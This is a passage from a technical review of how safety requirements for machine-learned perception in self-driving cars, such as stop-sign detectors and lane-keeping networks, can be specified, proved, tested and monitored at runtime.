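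*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works out such a connection for another sign detector. It starts from a safety objective for failing to confirm a sign and derives a probability of detection per image of roughly 0.82 to 0.91, with a minimum of five to seven detections to confirm the sign. It also sets a tolerable share of missed detections, about 0.187, by adding one standard deviation to the average share:

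tolerable share = p + √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the probability of missing the sign in one image and n is the number of images. Setting p = 0.087 and n = 8 would give this value.

The formula uses the binomial distribution, which assumes that detections in different images are independent. Under that assumption, a system that needs five detections in eight images to confirm a sign, and misses the sign in each image with probability 0.087, fails to confirm about 0.3% of signs. But successive images of a faded sign are almost identical, so a detector that misses the sign in the first image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector either detects a sign in all eight images or misses it in all eight, and the system fails to confirm 8.7% of signs, nearly 30 times as many. A team has to measure how strongly errors are correlated across images before it can convert an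 error rate per image into one per sign.

The limit on false detections is also poorly worded. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this permits false detections in up to 99% of frames. It could also be read as forbidding only false detections made with more than 99% confidence. Hawkins probably means that the component must make no false detection in at least 99% of the frames without a sign.

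Even that reading permits 1,080 false detections in an hour of driving without signs. If they were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in nine hours. But a billboard with a picture of a stop sign can cause false detections in every frame as the car approaches. One such billboard every ten minutes, each visible for 173 frames, would meet the 1% limit, and each could make the car brake for a nonexistent sign.

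### Whether average precision preserves the requirements

Hawkins then replaces the three detector requirements with a single limit, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision, an evaluation program sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list. After each box, it computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all labelled signs found so far). Average precision is the average of the precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, with precision counted as zero at levels the detector never reaches. Mean average precision is usually the mean of these values over all object classes.

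Hawkins describes this as a composite of the three requirements and says a team must justify why the threshold satisfies them. That is hard even in some simple cases.

A detector that finds 90% of the signs in the test images, with no false boxes, and never finds the rest has an average precision of 0.90. It passes but falls short of the 95% detection rate. The score also covers every possible confidence threshold, but the car uses only one. A detector can rank all true signs above all false ones and score 1.0, yet miss half the signs on the road because its threshold is too high.

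Precision, the share of reported signs that are real, depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a detector exactly meets both limits, finding the sign in 95% of frames that contain one and reporting a false sign in 1% of frames that do not. On 100 frames with a sign and 100 without, it produces 95 correct boxes and one false box, a precision of 99%. On a drive where 100 of 10,000 frames contain a sign, the same detector produces 95 correct boxes and 99 false ones, a precision of 49%.

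Position is harder still. The evaluation counts a box as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, that is an error of 25 centimetres at any distance, well within the permitted 1.2 metres.

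A detection with a high IoU can still produce a large error in estimated distance along the road. Suppose the same sign is 75 metres away and appears 10 pixels wide. If the detector's box lies inside the true one but is only 9 pixels wide and high, the IoU is 0.81. A car that estimates distance from the sign's apparent size would place it 83 metres away, an error of more than 8 metres.

Hawkins would have the team show that an IoU that violates the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box that violates the distance requirement also violates the precision requirement, and the 9-pixel box is a counterexample. A car with a good map or lidar may not depend on the size of the box, but then the evidence about position has to come from the map or lidar.

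Averaging over classes can hide even more. Hawkins's dataset has 43 classes of sign. If stop signs scored 0.06 and the other 42 classes scored 0.92, the mean would still be 0.90. The requirement refers to "detecting a stop sign", so a careful reader would calculate the score for that class alone.

Other work weights errors by their consequences. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) assumes that missing a pedestrian is generally worse than reporting one who is not there, partly because a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian but nothing prompts it to look for a missed one. It also cites work that gives less weight to pedestrians hidden behind others and to false reports far from the car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines detection quality with the object's relevance and the time taken to detect it. This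 metric is closer to the safety goal than average precision, but it is also a single number, so good results on one criterion may offset poor results on another.

Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, points out that the best method on a benchmark may not be good enough, and that a method with a lower average may be safe if it meets its safety requirements. This is a reason to keep the limits on missed signs, false signs and position separate. A team can still use average precision to compare candidate networks during development.

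### Conditions and data

A detector that performs well in sunshine may fail in fog, so Hawkins requires the same average precision across a table of conditions. The table has four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including any impossible ones. For instance, if glare comes only from the sun, the 432 combinations of glare and darkness are impossible.

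The table turns "works in bad weather" into conditions an engineer can plan tests for. However, the list is simplified. It does not define "medium" rain, and it omits snow and the signs that crossing guards hold up. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that existing frameworks do not explain how to identify the full range of degraded conditions, and proposes deriving them systematically from the factors that impair a sensor and combinations of those factors. This makes omissions less likely, but someone must still recognise each factor.

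It also matters whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each combination or only on average. If all 1,728 combinations counted equally, a detector could score zero in 172 of them and still average 0.90.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, avoid this by specifying the required performance separately for each condition. In their example, fine days make up 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night, which averages 88%. A network that recognised 95% in three conditions and only 25% on rainy nights would also average 88% but would fail their specification.

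Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements specification. They want to describe in advance the conditions, their frequencies and the performance required in each. Because this description also applies to images nobody has collected, the proposal conflicts less than it seems to with Salay and Czarnecki, who reject a set of examples as a substitute for a specification. However, the description does not define a pedestrian, so the labels still have to do that.

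Hawkins's data requirements show how much can go wrong in this last translation, even in an example where the team has checked each one:

- **Representative images.** The team used a different camera from the one in the target vehicle, but with comparable performance and the same resolution. The images come from Germany, where traffic drives on the right, so most signs stand on the opposite side of the road from those in the UK. The reported check covers the camera and not this difference.
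- **UK signs only.** The team removed German signs that do not apply in the UK. That cannot supply UK signs that the German images lack.
- **Complete boxes.** Each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. The team trained the people who drew the boxes and checked a random sample. This requirement settles a real question of specification, since without it one person might box the whole sign and another only the visible half.
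- **Equal numbers for every sign.** There were too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so the team merged these into one class. The resulting dataset is balanced, but the detector can no longer tell those signs apart.
- **Every viable combination of conditions.** Images with heavy rain were scarce, so the team added artificial ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

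Using equal numbers of images for each sign also conflicts with Salay and Czarnecki's principle that riskier inputs should be better represented so that the network makes fewer errors on them. By that principle, there should be more images of stop signs than of deer warnings.

A network may not respond to artificial weather as it does to real weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a standard mathematical model of fog and compared it with the fog in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The model reproduced the simulator's images reasonably well, but it changed their network's steering far more than the simulator's fog did. They abandoned it, along with mathematical models of night. Two kinds of fog can therefore look similar but affect a network differently, so looking at samples of the added images, as Hawkins's team did, is not enough to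 validate them. The comparison does not establish how the network would behave in real fog, because the simulator's fog is artificial too.

### One network from camera to steering

All these requirements apply only if the car has a stop-sign detector whose output someone can examine. Salay and Czarnecki limit their proposals to learned components inside a conventional system. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into driving commands, so it may not produce a box around the sign or a message to a planner. Without such an output, no one can check a requirement such as "detect the sign in 95% of frames".

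The safety goal stays the same, but engineers have to state the requirement as a limit on the car's actions. For lane keeping, Ghalan and colleagues show how to do this. Their simulated car is 2.164 metres wide and drives in a lane of 3.5 metres, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres on each side. A small constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. The car drives at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and L is 3.005 metres. For T, they use 1.85 seconds, the time for which they assume an error persists. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives a largest tolerable error of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

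This requirement is precise and needs no definition of a lane marking in pixels, but like the stop-sign requirement, it must account for errors over time. Ghalan and colleagues first applied the limit to the single worst frame, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. They then averaged the steering error over the whole lap, because a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car.

To check the limit, Ghalan and colleagues blended a clear image with a foggy, dark or low-sun image from the same camera position and bounded the steering for every strength of the blend, using linear bounds like those described earlier. They compared the results with simulated laps by four small networks, two trained only on clear images and two on all conditions. Excluding the clear condition, which passes automatically, the calculation matched the simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases. All six highway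 cases matched, but T had been chosen from the behaviour of cars on that road. The urban road is the fairer test, and four of its six cases matched. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane, but the calculation did not certify it because it also allows the fog or darkness to vary from place to place.

Averaging has the same weakness here as in the stop-sign requirement. Suppose fog raises the steering error to four times the limit in bends that make up a tenth of the lap, and has no effect elsewhere. The average is 0.4 times the limit, so the network passes. But by the formula above, an error of four times the limit uses up the margin in less than a second.

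One result may be an example of this. On the urban road, a car steered by a network trained on clear images left its lane in fog on every lap. The network's average steering error at that fog strength was 0.69 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker fog, at which the error reached 1.01 times the limit. That explains why the calculation did not produce a certificate, but not why the car failed in the stronger fog. The errors may have been concentrated in certain places, or the car may have drifted to positions where the camera images differed from those used in the calculation. In either case, keeping the average error within the limit did not keep the car in its lane.

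The study also covers only steering at constant speed, and its urban route excludes the two intersections. A similar requirement for stop signs would be that the network commands sufficient braking whenever an applicable stop sign is ahead. Braking is a number, so the output is easy to measure, but the presence of an applicable stop sign still has no definition in pixels. The specification gap is therefore in the precondition rather than the output.

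Another option is to place requirements on how the network is made. *UniSTPA* (2025) analyses a highway driving system by listing unsafe control actions and the ways they could arise, including during data preparation and training. Examples include optimisation that favours fast cruising over safe merging at ramps, and data that ignores regional differences in ramp design. The resulting requirements can remove causes of unsafe behaviour that nobody could express as a rule about images, but they do not indicate how often the finished network may still merge unsafely.

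There is still little public evidence on this point for end-to-end systems. According to the review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most published work reports better benchmark results, and formal verification of such networks is much less developed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026), a research agenda without experiments, argues against making a single opaque network the trusted core of a vehicle. Safety requirements are about objects and the relations between them, so the paper proposes that the system produce an explicit description of its surroundings that other software can check. A perception component that reports a pedestrian should also report the evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable, and it should be able to output "unknown". Some end-to-end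 designs already expose intermediate results of this kind, which would let a stop-sign requirement refer once more to something the system represents. This would also bring back the grounding problem, and the paper acknowledges that the link between sensor data and such concepts is often incomplete in open environments.

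## Proof and testing against application-specific requirements

Once a team has written down what a component must do in its vehicle, it can try to prove or test whether the component does it. A proof needs a mathematical description of everything the requirement mentions. Two cars on a motorway are easy to describe, because their positions, speeds and braking strengths determine whether they collide. Camera images are much harder to describe, so proofs tend to be weaker for components that work more directly with them.

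### A collision proof for two cars

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried to prove that a neural network driving a car on a highway never hits another car. They worked from a published case study with a written specification and a simulator. The case they concentrate on has two cars in a single lane, with the network's car behind. A collision means that the distance between the cars' positions falls below one car length. The model makes these assumptions:

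- Neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed.
- The front car may brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as it physically can.
- The network's car can always brake with at least a guaranteed strength, which may be lower than the front car's.
- The network's car reconsiders its action at least once every T seconds.

The team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for software that controls moving objects, to prove that the rear car never hits the front car if it obeys a particular rule. Under this rule, the rear car may take an action only if it could continue that action until its next decision, then brake with the guaranteed strength, and still stop in time even if the front car immediately starts braking as hard as it can.

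For example, suppose both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 m/s, and T is one second. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², so it stops after 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The rear car is only guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s².

| Rear car's action for the next second | Distance it travels before standstill | Distance it needs to the front car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 50 m | 50 − 25 + 5 = 30 m |
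| Keep its speed | 20 + 50 = 70 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 21.5 + 66.1 = 87.6 m | 67.6 m |

If the cars are 40 metres apart, the rule permits only braking.

A car that obeys the rule at one decision can still stop in time at the next. The proof repeats this step, so it covers trips of any length. It excludes only starting positions from which a crash is already unavoidable.

This proof establishes sufficiency, meaning that a controller that follows the rule avoids collisions whenever the model's assumptions hold. Conformance must be checked separately because a trained network may not follow the rule. Prebet and colleagues checked it with NCubeV, a verifier that can handle the squared speeds in the braking formula. The network receives the cars' positions and speeds and chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. NCubeV searches for situations where a safe stop is still possible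 but the network chooses a forbidden action. If there were none, the two cars in the model would never crash, however long the trip.

### Counterexamples and a mismatch in the simulator

Before they could check a network, Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator did not match the specification. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car, but in the configuration used by the case study's networks, it only lowers a target speed. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, braking lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not apply to that car, so the team trained a new network that controls acceleration directly.

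NCubeV took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 input regions in which the new network breaks the rule. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. The simulations produced 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

The team attributes the failures largely to the simulator. Its cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond. The network also trained with brakes that always worked at full strength, although the specification allows them to be weaker. In a separate test with weaker brakes and a front car that made emergency stops, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Software that overrode forbidden actions during the drive prevented all of these crashes.

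For a second network, the team made emergency stops common in training and assumed the brakes had a fixed strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking front car. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions in which it breaks the rule, and simulations from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car and 4,852 in the usual traffic. The number of regions doesn't measure how often the network fails, because regions differ in size and some may describe situations that rarely occur.

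So the rule has a proof, but neither network satisfies it. Even a network that satisfied it would depend on exact positions and speeds, which the model supplies. A camera or another sensor has to estimate them in a real car.

### A generative model in place of the camera

To include the camera in a proof, engineers need a description of the images it can deliver. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a generative model for this. Their variational autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses a grey image of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers, and the decoder turns eight numbers back into an image. The method, called SEVIN, works as follows:

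1. A simulated car drives around a track on autopilot while the simulator records images and steering commands.
2. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild these images.
3. The software collects the codes of images that go with steering to the left, and draws a region around them in the space of eight numbers. It does the same for steering to the right.
4. The decoder's output becomes the input of the steering network, so the two form one larger network. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that every code in the "left" region leads to steering that is not to the right.

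The verifier therefore searches over eight numbers instead of 5,120 pixel values. In the researchers' comparison, this took about a tenth as long as checking the pixels. Unlike local robustness, the property also refers to the task, since it specifies which way the car should steer.

Parameshwaran and Wang checked five properties on each of two steering networks, two about the direction of steering and three about its size. The tool proved all of them for clean images, and proved 45 of 50 cases when the images also varied in brightness or blur. One of the five failures concerned direction. When brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original, the tool did not confirm that the larger network never steers left on images that call for steering right.

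These proofs cover the images that the decoder can produce. To extend them to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a camera image with the decoder's version barely changes the steering, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. A team can measure that difference only on images it has recorded. A decoder trained on one simulated track was not trained to produce images of a crossing guard with a stop sign, so a proof about its images is unlikely to cover one.

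The paper says it groups images into regions by the recorded steering command, but one of its formulas groups them by the steering network's own output. If the software followed that formula, a network that steered the wrong way on an image would move that image into the other region, so the check would mainly show that the network is consistent with itself.

Even with correctly labelled regions, the proof supports only the claim that the network conforms to its specification. It leaves out the car's motion, which the researchers plan to add later. A network that steers very slightly left in a sharp left bend satisfies the direction property, but the car still leaves the road.

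### Perception contracts

Another approach is to draw a line between the perception software and the controller. A perception contract is a bound on the error in what the perception software reports, tight enough that the controller can keep the car safe despite the error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract by two conditions. In the notation used here, K is a set of safe states that the controller should keep the car in, and B(x) is the set of reports that the contract permits when the car's true state is x:

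- Conformance: for every state x in K and every environment e under consideration, the actual report h(x, e) is in B(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in K and every report in B(x), the controller's action leaves the car in K.

Correctness corresponds to sufficiency here, and an engineer can work it out by hand for the stop-sign car. The car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it starts braking when the detector estimates that the sign is 35 metres away or less, the estimate can be up to 4 metres too long, ignoring the time between frames. With the camera assumed earlier, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears about 24 pixels wide from 31 metres. If the detector's box is two pixels too narrow, the estimate is about 34 metres, which the contract permits, but an error of three pixels raises it to 35.4 metres and the car brakes too late. If the detector reports nothing, there is no estimate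 and the car doesn't brake.

This arithmetic does not require a definition of a stop sign in pixels. The difficulty is instead in establishing conformance, meaning that the detector's error stays below 4 metres for every sign in every permitted kind of weather.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), a forerunner of this idea, presents a method that learns to estimate a system's state from images, learns a bound on the error, and then designs a controller that keeps the system close to the states it visited during training. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies automated landing and mentions uses of this kind of reasoning in lane following and drone formations.

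Miao and colleagues tested their version on a simulated cruise control that uses neural networks to find the car ahead and the lane markings. From each camera estimate, their software infers a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios, and this correction kept the car safe in 33 of them. Scenarios with the correction took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 failed because the inferred set did not always contain the true state, which is a failure of conformance.

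Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) also learned such a set from data in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, and designed it to contain the true value with high probability. A quadcopter using the set landed safely on a pad, while one relying on the camera estimate alone failed.

Nobody in this work proves conformance for a real camera and network. Miao and colleagues say the whole pipeline is too complex for such a proof, so researchers check conformance on recorded data, and experts choose which environmental factors to include. For a road vehicle, the developer would have to do this, and would need the true distance to each sign, from a survey or a more accurate sensor, in all the conditions that the contract covers.

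A bound on the probability of failure that holds in one town may not hold in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fundamental gap between verification and the validity of its assumptions, and proposes a guarantee with two probabilities. Data from a known environment give a range for the probability of each perception error. The first probability in the guarantee is the highest probability of failure for any values in those ranges, which a verification tool calculates. The second is the probability that the error rates in a new environment also lie in those ranges, based on data from that environment.

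For a sign detector, the result might be "with 90% confidence, the car stops correctly on at least 99% of approaches". If the new town has more faded signs, the confidence falls below 90% while the 99% threshold stays the same. This makes the assumption about the environment visible, but someone still has to collect data in the new town. Peper and colleagues tried the method only on an artificial navigation task and a standard toy problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill.

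### The haze test

Testing avoids the need to describe every image, but covers only the images tested. Hawkins continues the worked example of a traffic-sign detector with a test in fog. People outside the development team assembled the verification images, including combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Where real images were unavailable, they altered existing ones.

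The team then used DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification to find how strong a change to the images can be before the network fails its requirement. The chosen network kept the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is subject to the weaknesses of mean average precision as a measure.

The test was meant to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The reported result includes no measurements of drivers, so it does not show this. An experiment like Hu and colleagues', which measured how well people recognised cars in degraded photographs, could provide the comparison.

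A haze level is also not a fog density. Suppose the level is the share of the light in the image that comes from the haze, as in the fog calculation earlier. At 0.5, the difference between the white letters and the red background is half what it was. In real fog, that share grows with distance. A standard formula for the contrast that remains at distance d is

contrast = 0.05^(d / V)

where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Contrast falls to one half at about 0.23 × V. For a sign 35 metres away, the tested range therefore covers fog with a visibility of about 150 metres or more. For a sign at 80 metres, where the detector's requirement begins, it covers only a visibility of about 350 metres or more.

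The test supports conformance because it measures whether the detector meets its stated score in one kind of bad weather. It relies on the assumption that artificial haze affects the network as fog does, which Ghalan and colleagues found unsafe for a different fog model. It also relies on a score of 0.90 being enough for the safety goal. Hawkins notes that a team can respond to such a result by limiting how much fog the vehicle may drive in. The vehicle then needs a way to measure how thick the fog is.

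### Scenario and situation coverage

A team also has to decide which conditions to test. Scenario coverage measures how many of the listed conditions a test set contains. Testing every combination is often impractical, so testers may instead cover every pair of values, such as heavy rain with darkness. Hawkins's six features have 1,728 combinations but only 183 such pairs. If all combinations are possible, 25 well-chosen images can cover every pair.

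Such a measure can reveal a serious omission. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test set. The coverage measure showed that the set had no images with snow. When they added artificial snow, the network missed 32.6%.

Their other case study, a network that marks railway tracks in images, shows how the measure can mislead. The test images contained 712 of the 714 listed pairs, for a coverage of 99.7%, but the list of conditions left out fog. With artificial fog, the network's score for overlap with the true track area fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to count a scenario as covered, so full coverage gives little information about how often the network fails in each scenario.

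Situation coverage applies the same idea to the circumstances a system may face in operation. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* uses it for camera faults, which it sorts into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each fault has a few possible states. A lens, for example, may have no significant scratches, tolerable ones, or scratches that impair detection. The paper lists the feasible combinations within each group and attaches them to requirements such as detecting pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing.

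The five lists have between 12 and 108 combinations each. A scratched lens and low light belong to different groups, so a team that wants to test them together has to combine lists. Combining all five gives about 80.6 million situations. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical ones to future work and reports no tests. Its list of faults also omits rare effects such as ghost images caused by reflections.

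Conformance tests depend on the claim that they represent the roads and weather in the operational design domain, and coverage supports that claim. Coverage assumes that the list of conditions includes every one that matters and that images within a category are alike. Someone who knows roads and cameras has to justify both assumptions.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A team can search for the conditions in which the car fails instead of covering a list evenly. For a stop sign, the search could vary the fog, the height of the sun, the angle of the sign and the position of a parked lorry. After each simulated approach, the software records how far before the line the car stopped. It then changes the conditions in whichever direction reduces that distance, until the car crosses the line or the search runs out of time.

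*Refining Perception Contracts* describes one tool of this general kind, VerifAI, which other researchers used to analyse and redesign a neural network that guides taxiing aircraft. The choice of starting points can greatly affect test results. In 2025 work by Prebet and colleagues, the second network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary runs but thousands of crashes in runs that started from the verifier's counterexamples.

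A crash in simulation can refute either step of the argument. If the detector violated its requirement, the claim that the components meet their requirements is false. If every component met its requirement, either the requirements are insufficient or an assumption is false. Both conclusions depend on the simulator.

Some of the crashes that Prebet and colleagues found came from numerical errors in the simulator. In 181 cases in the usual traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which contradicted the proof. This happened because the simulator calculates motion in small time steps. In the simplest method, the car moves through each step at the speed it had at the beginning of the step. A car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² should stop after 40 metres, but the simulated car needs 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 with 100. If a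 stationary car is 40.5 metres ahead, only the coarser simulation reports a crash. In almost all the cases where an emergency stop produced a false crash, the network's own actions still led to a crash in the finer simulation.

A search that visits dangerous conditions on purpose will find more failures than ordinary driving would, so the number it finds is not a failure rate. The 45 unsafe scenarios in the 2026 study by Miao and colleagues show that the cruise control can fail, but not how often it would on a road. If a search finds no failures, the car may be safe, the search may have missed a failure, or the simulator may not contain the condition that causes one.

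### How many signs a test needs

To estimate a failure rate, a team needs encounters drawn from the same mix that the car will meet in use. Suppose the detector misses each applicable sign with probability p, and that one miss does not affect the next. The probability that it finds n signs in a row is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a team wants to claim that p is below some limit. It chooses n large enough that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of finding every sign:

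(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3 / p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss | Time for one car that passes 20 signs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
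| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4.1 years |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 410 years |

The 95% means that if the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at least 95% of such tests would include a miss. It is not the probability that the detector is good enough, because that also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

A test can allow one miss and still support the claim, but it then needs 4,742 encounters for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The team has to choose that plan in advance. If it instead makes a small change after each failed test and starts again, the detector may eventually pass by luck. A detector whose true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-sign test each time, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

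A good detector can also fail, because one that misses only 1 sign in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of missing at least one sign in 2,995 encounters.

By the same formula, the second highway network's 1,000 runs without a crash support a crash rate below about 0.3% for starting positions drawn in the same way. This is consistent with the thousands of crashes from the verifier's counterexamples, because those runs began in situations that the random sample may rarely have included.

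### Correlated frames, a different road mix and software updates

The formula counts independent encounters, and video frames are not independent. In the earlier example, a car approaching at 50 km/h records about 173 frames of each sign within 80 metres. A test with 2,995 frames therefore contains only about 17 signs. A common approximation for the number of independent observations is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

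where m is the number of frames per sign. The correlation ρ is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if the detector either finds a sign in all its frames or misses it in all of them.

| Correlation between frames of one sign | Effective number of observations | Miss rate that 2,995 frames without a miss rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 165 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 17 | 16% |

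Counting each approach as one encounter removes most of this problem, but it does not help if the car passes the same 30 signs 100 times. A detector that handles those signs well may still fail on others.

The result also applies only to the mix of roads and weather in the test. If a tenth of the signs had snow on them, Sahu and Carlan's network would miss 0.9 × 3.33% + 0.1 × 32.6% = 6.3% of signs, almost twice the rate without snow.

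A test without any misses can hide the same weakness. If 1% of 2,995 signs have snow on them, the test includes about 30 such signs. Finding all of them rules out only a miss rate above 9.5% in snow. To support the claim of 1 miss in 1,000 for snow, the team needs 2,995 snowy signs. To support it separately for each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations, the team needs about 5.2 million signs.

Strictly, the count of encounters restarts at zero when a software update retrains the network, because the new network may miss signs that the old one found. If a developer updates the detector every 30 days and each test car passes 20 signs a day, reaching 3 million encounters before the next update would take about 5,000 cars.

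The developer can avoid much of that driving by running the new network on recorded images. This tests the detector but not the whole car, because a car that brakes differently would have recorded different images. The developer also has to keep the recordings out of the training data, or the result is weak evidence of how well the network detects new signs.

An update is easier to handle if it leaves the detector's behaviour unchanged. If a tool proves that the old and new networks give the same output for every input, the earlier results on the detector still apply. This could work for an update that only makes the network faster, but not for one meant to detect more signs, because that update has to change some outputs.

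Statistical testing gives evidence of conformance when the requirement is a rate, such as at most one missed sign in 1,000. It assumes that the encounters are independent, that the test mix matches the roads where the car will drive, and that the software stays the same. Someone must still show sufficiency, meaning that the car is safe enough if it misses one sign in 1,000. The test also needs correct labels, because a sign that nobody labelled cannot be counted as a miss.

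## Evidence from monitors and from vehicles in service

Tests cover only the roads and weather that a team thought to include. Cars in service also encounter conditions that the team didn't foresee, which can reveal missing requirements. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a component while the car drives, can catch some of these cases as they happen. Others become visible only in the records of a whole fleet.

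### Checking outputs against a rule

A monitor can work with a partial specification because it only has to detect some wrong outputs. For the stop-sign detector, one rule could be that a sign reported at 40 metres must not vanish from the output before the car passes it. If the sign vanishes, the detector may have failed, the first report may have been false, or a lorry may have moved in front of the sign. The monitor can't distinguish between these cases, but the car can slow down until it has a clearer view.

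Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a framework of this kind called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). A silent failure is a confident but wrong output that causes no crash or error message. FAME works as follows:

1. Engineers write a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities may change over time.
2. A tool turns the rule into a small program.
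3. In the car, this program reads the sensor data and the network's outputs and reports any violation.
4. A violation triggers a prepared response, such as a controlled stop, a switch to a simpler backup or a lower speed.
5. The system stores the data from the violation, which engineers use to retrain the network or improve the rules.

One of their example rules is:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

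G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

Yang and Wang tested a monitor on the YOLOv4 object detector in the CARLA simulator. For any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the monitor's rule required detection with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 harder ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of the failures (93.5%). The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

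The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang give an upper limit for false alarms of 3.6% of scenarios. If a scenario lasted one minute, that limit would allow about two needless emergency stops an hour. They give no false-alarm rate for the 69 hard scenarios in which the network did not fail, where false alarms seem most likely.

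### What the monitor missed

Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5% is the share of violations of one rule that the monitor detected. The share of dangerous errors it would detect may be different. In one of the detected failures, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The network detected the pedestrian throughout, so an emergency stop might have been the more dangerous response.

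In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects that the network classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang call this "a specification gap, not a monitor failure". They propose a new rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the true label of each object, but a car on the road has no such labels. A monitor in the car would need other evidence, such as lidar measurements showing that the object labelled as a statue is walking.

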